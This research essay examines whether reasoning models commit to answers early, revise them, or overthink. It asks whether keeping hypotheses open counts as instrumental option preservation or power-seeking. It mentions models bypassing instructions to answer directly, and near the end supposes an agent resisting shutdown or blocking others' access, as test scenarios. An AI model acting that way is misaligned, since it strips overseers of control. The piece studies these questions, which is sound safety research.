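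The oracle may also have misread those five runs. Han and colleagues could usually identify a name one token before the model wrote it, so a reading of "walk" immediately before "drive" is suspicious. The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the activations included the written recommendation to walk, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if Jo offered it a choice between walking and driving, but in only two if Jo asked an open question. Jo calls the activation results preliminary. The behavioural result is much clearer, but it comes from one question and one 8-billion-parameter model.

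Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked for premature commitment in questions about images. They took the multiple-choice questions that a model had answered incorrectly and scored every option before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. They counted an error as premature if the wrong option the model eventually chose ranked first by the midpoint and stayed first at every later checkpoint. On average across five sets of questions, 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors were premature. In the rest, the wrong option took a lasting lead only after the midpoint.

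An option can rank first before the model has settled on it. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option had an average score of 0.285 and the correct one 0.266, which looks more like uncertainty than a settled choice. There is also no figure comparable to the 33.8% for questions the model answered correctly. If the model settles by the midpoint just as often on those questions, early commitment would not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The 33.8% comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, with only five checkpoints per trace.

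### Forking tokens

Another approach is to look for where the text could easily have continued differently. At most positions in a trace, one token is almost certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the tokens at the few high-entropy positions forking tokens.

The paper compares two ways of training Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters using DAPO, one that bases updates on all tokens and one that uses only the 20% with the highest entropy. It concludes that the high-entropy tokens produce most of the improvement in reasoning, and that the rest contribute little and may even hinder the two larger models. This is partly because an update changes a token's own score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The change is therefore 50 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.5 as for one with 0.99, if both have the same advantage.

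A model's choice between two likely next tokens may not affect its answer. Suppose a model will continue with either "factor" or "substitute", with equal probability, so the entropy of the next token is log 2. If both methods lead to the answer 12 nine times out of ten, the choice doesn't change how likely the model is to reach 12. If "factor" always leads to 12 and "substitute" always leads to 15, the choice determines the answer. The entropy is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to complete both branches many times to find out whether the answer is still open at a forking token.

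### Revision, recovery and switching

Forced answers give more direct evidence that models change their answers while reasoning. In Scalena and colleagues' counts for gpt-oss-20b, 41% of MATH-500 traces included at least one confident provisional answer that differed from the final one, and 15% included two or more. On GPQA-Diamond, 65% included at least one.

Some of these provisional answers are probably partial results. In one example, gemma-4 worked out an answer as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. If researchers interrupt such a calculation early, the model may answer 21 without ever having considered it a solution. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same MATH-500 problem twice, typically about 71% of the provisional answers found in either trace appeared in both. The model may tend to make the same mistakes, or both traces may work through the same intermediate values. Multiple-choice questions largely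 avoid the problem of partial results, so the 65% on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of competing hypotheses.

A model that revises its answer has not necessarily recovered from a mistake, because the new answer may also be wrong. A test of recovery would start the model with a wrong opening, let it continue, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy after a neutral opening. The experiment with altered numbers does not test recovery, because the model had to answer immediately and had no chance to correct the errors.

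Pan and colleagues sometimes recovered a correct answer without changing the model's flawed reasoning. They did this by shifting some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its final answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of right answers wrong. On a matched set of questions, the shift in attention gained 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for asking for the answer again. The information needed for a correct answer was therefore still available in some cases, but the model did not use it without intervention.

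A model can also switch approaches too often, which researchers call underthinking. Suppose a problem has three possible approaches that each take 1,000 tokens to complete, and only one works. With 3,000 tokens, a model can complete all three and find the solution, but if it switches every 500 tokens and starts afresh each time, it will complete none. Dropping a hopeless approach after 200 tokens, however, saves 800, so we can't tell whether a model switches too much from the number of switches alone, without knowing what the abandoned approaches would have produced.

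Trace length also doesn't show whether switching between answers is wasteful. On MATH-500, the median gpt-oss-20b trace had 252 tokens when it contained no differing provisional answers at any level of confidence, and 893 when it contained four or more. Harder problems could cause both the longer traces and the additional provisional answers. In the BARL experiments, the untrained model's frequent reconsidering hints at wasteful switching, but training changed more than how often the model switched.

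Phrases that suggest a change of mind don't reliably indicate a real one. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden insights almost exclusively in responses where their probes also detected large shifts in the preferred answer. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it. Both findings can be true because the first study compared whole responses, while the second compared parts of the same trace. A response in which the model really changes its mind may also contain many expressions of doubt that don't affect its answer.

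### Are several answers open at the same time?

The confidence measurements suggest that models usually consider answers one after another. If a model held two strong candidates together for long, its confidence would spend much of the trace at intermediate levels. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, confidence was mostly near the bottom or top of its range. Typically, a trace began with no confident answer, sometimes went through one or more provisional answers, and then reached one that lasted. Many answers may have some probability during the first stretch, but this can simply mean the model has not worked anything out yet.

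Much of the remaining text comes after the choice. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, text after the choice made up 32–57% of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 77–87% for gemma-4. These figures probably overstate how much of the text was pointless, because researchers identify the point of choice with hindsight. In the earlier example of a check that is right 90% of the time, the model begins by favouring A, and the check agrees with A in 58% of cases. In those cases, a researcher would conclude that the model had settled on A before the check, even though a result against A would have changed its answer.

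Early exit is a fairer test because the probe's stopping signal can't depend on the rest of the trace. Accuracy falls at the more aggressive settings, possibly because the probe classifies a provisional answer as final, or because stopping cuts off a check that would have corrected the answer. In either case, the model could still have changed its answer when it was stopped.

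## Does keeping hypotheses open count as instrumental option preservation?

A model can usually still change its answer until it stops generating. Whether this counts as preserving options depends first on what the options are. They could be strings the model can write, answers it can submit, or states of the outside world it can bring about.

### What a closed episode keeps open

Every token rules out some strings, and all ordinary tokens rule out the same number. But every answer usually stays reachable until the model stops or has almost no tokens left. In a closed episode, the model only writes text and submits an answer, so states of the outside world play no part.

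Suppose a company asks a model whether to delete an old database. In a closed episode, the model can write "delete it", notice that the payroll system still uses the database, and submit "keep it" instead, all without affecting the database. Now suppose the model has access to the company's computers and there is no backup. If it runs the delete command, no later text can bring the database back. If it holds off, it keeps two states of the world reachable, one with the database and one without.

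The answer from a closed episode can still affect the world, because the company may act on it. But the company makes that decision, and the model has no further choices to keep open.

### A test with three conditions

A behaviour counts as instrumental option preservation if it meets three conditions:

- It keeps more outcomes reachable than the alternative would.
- Keeping them reachable helps with many different goals.
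- The behaviour occurs because it helps.

The condition about goals comes from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The condition about causes rules out cases where options stay open by accident. For example, a student who writes slowly may hand in her exam at the last minute. She could have changed any answer until then, but she didn't take that long in order to keep that option.

| Behaviour | More outcomes reachable? | Helps with many goals? | Occurs because it helps? |
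|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding an answer | Yes, compared with submitting one | Yes, if the model can still learn something | Unclear |
| Listing candidates | No, because the model can submit an answer it never listed | The list can help if the model then compares them | Unclear |
| Backtracking | No, but it can make the right answer more likely | It can help if the abandoned approach was wrong | Sometimes |
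| Hedging the final answer | No, because the episode is over | Rarely, if the grader accepts only one answer | Depends on how training scored hedges |
| Writing on to avoid stopping | Yes, until the token limit | Only if the extra text can change the answer | Often not |

Withholding an answer comes closest to counting as instrumental option preservation. It keeps more answers reachable than submitting one does, but no more than writing a tentative answer that the model can replace later.

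Listing candidates and backtracking change how likely the model is to reach each answer but don't change which answers it can reach. Writing down a good idea also does not ensure that the model uses it. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that over 70% of incorrect responses from reasoning models contained at least one correct line of thought. Two other models judged whether each line could lead to the right answer, and they may have overcounted because they were shown that answer. But the right answer was still reachable when the reasoning models switched to another approach, so having it available was not enough for them to reach it.

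A hedge such as "12, or possibly 15" keeps the reader's options open rather than the model's. Its value depends on the grader. If 12 is correct with probability 0.6 and 15 with probability 0.4, submitting 12 scores 0.6 on average. The hedge scores 1 with a grader that accepts any response containing the right answer, and 0 with one that requires a single answer.

### The case for counting delay

Delaying the answer helps with almost any question whose answer the model does not yet know. If four answers are equally likely, an immediate guess is right a quarter of the time, while a model that can work out the answer first will be right every time. Delay helps almost regardless of the model's goal. Even a model whose goal is to mislead the user does better if it works out the right answer first, because it can then be sure of giving a wrong one. Delay does not help with goals that don't depend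 on knowing the right answer, such as answering "B" to every question, and it interferes with the goal of answering quickly.

Common usage also supports counting keeping hypotheses open as instrumental option preservation. Tarsney lists information and keeping one's options open among the usual candidates for convergent instrumental goals. Turner and Tadepalli describe power-seeking as "keeping options open and staying alive", and a model that delays its answer does something similar to both within its episode.

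### The case against

Delay mostly preserves the chance to learn. The agents in the original power-seeking theorems already know their reward functions, and they benefit from having more options because a larger set of outcomes is more likely to contain the one they like best. A model that already knew the right answer would gain nothing from delay. This suggests that delay should be classed as gathering information rather than keeping options open. The distinction is not sharp, however, since the authority that postponed building on the valley also waited to learn, and economists call the benefit of doing so an option value.

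Keeping hypotheses open also doesn't take control away from anyone else. Tarsney's argument that power is partly rivalrous applies to money or to control of a company's servers, but one model's ability to answer "C" does not stop anyone else from answering "D". Other people only have to wait longer and give up some computing power. The closest case to a conflict is when someone wants the model to stop reasoning and it continues. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models may bypass instructions that tell them to answer directly.

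The options also expire at the reset. If the model could save notes or files between tasks, what it kept could accumulate.

Delay, then, seems to preserve options in the economists' sense when the model can still learn something. Calling it power-seeking would be misleading because the model gains no lasting control over anything. Whether the delay is instrumental depends on why the model delays.

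### Does the reward make endless reasoning optimal?

One possible explanation is that the reward favours delay. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, model reasoning as a series of attempts to make progress. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the answer is correct if at least K attempts have succeeded when the model stops. They claim to prove that if the reward doesn't penalise length, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

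The theorem is wrong as stated. A policy that stops after its Kth success is always correct and needs K/p attempts on average, which is six if K is 3 and p is 1/2. The proof replaces a policy that stops too early with one that continues until it has K successes, but the replacement can also have a finite expected length.

The conclusion does hold for a model that can't tell which attempts have succeeded. If it needs one success and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/2, it has a 99.9% chance of being correct after ten attempts, and an eleventh adds about 0.05 percentage points. Every further attempt adds a little more, so no finite number is best. Without a length penalty, the reward does not discourage extra text, but extra text is valuable only if the model might not have succeeded yet.

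Zhai and colleagues' measurements do not depend on the theorem. They took 1,880 correct traces from four models on two sets of mathematics problems and forced an answer after each step. Depending on the model and problem set, 61–93% of the steps came after the forced answer was first correct. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, one step was typically enough. This may be partly because the models could answer some questions without any reasoning, and the measure does not separate those questions out. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same partial traces, the range fell to 31–60%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model first reached its final answer.

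Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, seem to write long responses for different reasons. On MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 44% of the longest tenth of its responses, compared with 93% at its best length. For Qwen3, the figures were 84% and 100%. Qwen3's redundancy also varied less between attempts at the same problem. Zhai and colleagues conclude that long responses from DeepSeek-R1 are a sign of difficulty, whereas Qwen3 writes at length by default. That would suggest Qwen3's extra text is more a habit than a response to uncertainty, although correlations between length and accuracy can't establish the cause.

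### Reward as a source of habits

The original power-seeking theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner later rejected this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, for example, strengthens routines such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot need not value the reward or even represent it. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a family that also includes GRPO.

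Suppose a model checks its work in half of its responses. The responses with a check are correct 70% of the time and the others 50%, so training makes checking more likely. But the update does not record why the checks helped. It could teach the model to check when uncertain, or just make the words "let me verify" more likely after any calculation.

In 2023 Turner added a warning to his post about the pixel-flipping agent. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. He expected the post to damage readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his argument about reward. He has also said that the theorems may still be informative about an agent that plans with its own internal utility function. Applying them to a model that keeps hypotheses open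 would require evidence that the model plans this way and that its goals concern outcomes that keeping hypotheses open preserves.

Turner's view of reward is contested. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts in his essay that some algorithms, under suitable conditions, converge on a policy that is optimal for the reward. He has since conceded that language models understand the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning that aims at it. Similarly, a model that has read many descriptions of people checking doubtful results may already have some ability to judge when a check is worth the delay, and training could strengthen that ability.

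### What "instrumental" means for a habit

A driver may check her mirror without thinking before she turns. Her instructor taught her the habit because it prevents accidents, so its usefulness explains why she has it. But she may also check it in an empty car park, where it makes no difference.

Delay could be instrumental in the same limited way. Training would have reinforced it because it led to correct answers, but its usefulness on the current question would play no part in the model's decision to continue. The condition about causes would then hold for the model's training but not for its present behaviour.

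A habit of delaying should appear wherever the text resembles the training problems, even if delay is pointless. A model that responds to the value of waiting should delay in unfamiliar situations where waiting helps and stop where it does not. Arguments about instrumental convergence depend on this second kind of behaviour, because they imply that an agent will find new means to its ends in new circumstances, such as resisting shutdown when nobody trained it to. A model may also fall between the two, with a learned tendency to continue that depends partly on how uncertain it is.

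### Revealing the answer

Giving a model the answer removes most of its reason to delay, provided the model treats the answer as correct. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted complete correct solutions into the reasoning of models working on AIME 2024 problems, at the start and after each line of thought, then let the models continue.

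The models often wrote much more text and doubted or discarded the solution. In one case, a model accepted the correct answer of 315 almost 3,000 tokens later, citing the time it had left. In another, a model began to accept the solution consistently after its 17th line of thought, a pattern that appeared only twice. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that faulty credit assignment in training causes models to delay until they reach a certain length or recognise some unknown pattern.

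Nobody told the models that the solutions were correct. The text presented each one as the model's own work, usually after the word "Alternatively". The 90% check from the earlier example would be worth 0.4 to a model that gave such a solution a 50% chance against one rival, but nothing to a model that gave it a 99% chance. In a better experiment, researchers would tell the model in some trials that a reliable source had verified the solution and in others that it was an unverified guess. A model that responds to the value of checking should write much less after the verified solution than after the guess.

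Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and reflects excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. Injecting a guess changed the amount of redundant reasoning, and removing the question from the model's input partway through reduced it. These results fit a learned reaction to conflict, but the model could instead be responding to the value of checking. Two conflicting answers are a good reason to check again, and a model that can no longer see the question has less to check against.

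### Making further checking useless

If a question omits a number needed for the calculation, no amount of reasoning can supply it. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and compared models' responses to the original and altered versions. The table gives average response lengths in tokens and the percentage of responses to the altered problems that identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are not reasoning models.

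| Model | Complete problem | Number missing | Identified the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the number was missing. They often noticed the omission early but then reread the question repeatedly and guessed at what the user meant. In a simpler example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens in response to "What is the value of a?" and answered 2.

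This is the best evidence here that a model can keep delaying its answer after the delay has stopped being useful. But for a model trained mostly on questions with answers, a question that seems to have none may be a sign that it has misread the problem, so rereading could be worthwhile for a while. Researchers could test this by telling the model that half the questions have no answer and that it will get full credit for saying so. Fan and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

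### Changing the budget

A budget test should vary the penalty per token separately from the maximum number of tokens allowed. The 500-token check in the earlier example was worth making at a penalty of 0.0001 per token, but at 0.001 the total penalty would be 0.5, more than the 0.3 the check adds. Raising the limit from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 should make no difference if the model needs only 500. A model that responds to the value of checking should therefore skip the check when the penalty rises to 0.001, but behave the same when only the limit rises.

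*When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) tests something similar in agents that pay for the passages they retrieve before answering. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, one agent retrieved an average of 1.28 passages and was competitive with the best fixed methods for selecting evidence. But how well agents took costs into account depended on the model and the task, and changing the budget revealed cases where agents misjudged whether they had enough evidence. The results are only indirect evidence about closed reasoning because these agents receive new information from outside.

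In closed reasoning, internalizing a token budget looks more like a habit, because the models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a token cap kept writing short responses when they were allowed more tokens. The models may have had no information that the limit had changed, so an experiment's prompt should include both the limit and the penalty for using tokens.

### Making the first answer binding

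An early answer commits the model only if the grader takes the first answer rather than the last. Researchers could announce one of these rules before each question and record how many tokens the model writes before its first answer. If the model is responding to option value, it should write more before answering when the first answer is binding and a useful check is available, but not when checking is useless. If it is following a fixed habit, it should write the same amount under both rules. The researchers should not retrain the model under the new rule, because training could instil a new habit that looks like a response to option value. They should also word the rule in several unfamiliar ways, in case the model has only learned to write more when it sees a phrase such as "final answer only".

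### Does the habit carry over to lasting consequences?

A direct test of carry-over would compare a model before and after reinforcement learning on closed questions, with both versions acting as agents in a simulated company. The researchers would vary whether the agent can undo an action and whether waiting brings useful information, which gives four conditions.

An agent that responds to option value should wait only when the action is permanent and the agent will learn something useful by waiting. An agent with a general habit of delay should wait in all four conditions. If training has taught the model to keep options open for their own sake, it should avoid permanent actions even when it has nothing to learn.

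The comparison with the original model matters because that model might already have learned from human writing to be careful with permanent actions. If the trained model waits longer than the original in all four conditions, training on closed questions has made it slower in general. If it waits longer only before permanent actions, training has affected how it treats lasting options. Testing whether this extends to power over other people would also require giving the agent ways to keep its own options open by limiting what others can do, such as blocking a colleague's access to the database or preventing an administrator from switching it off.
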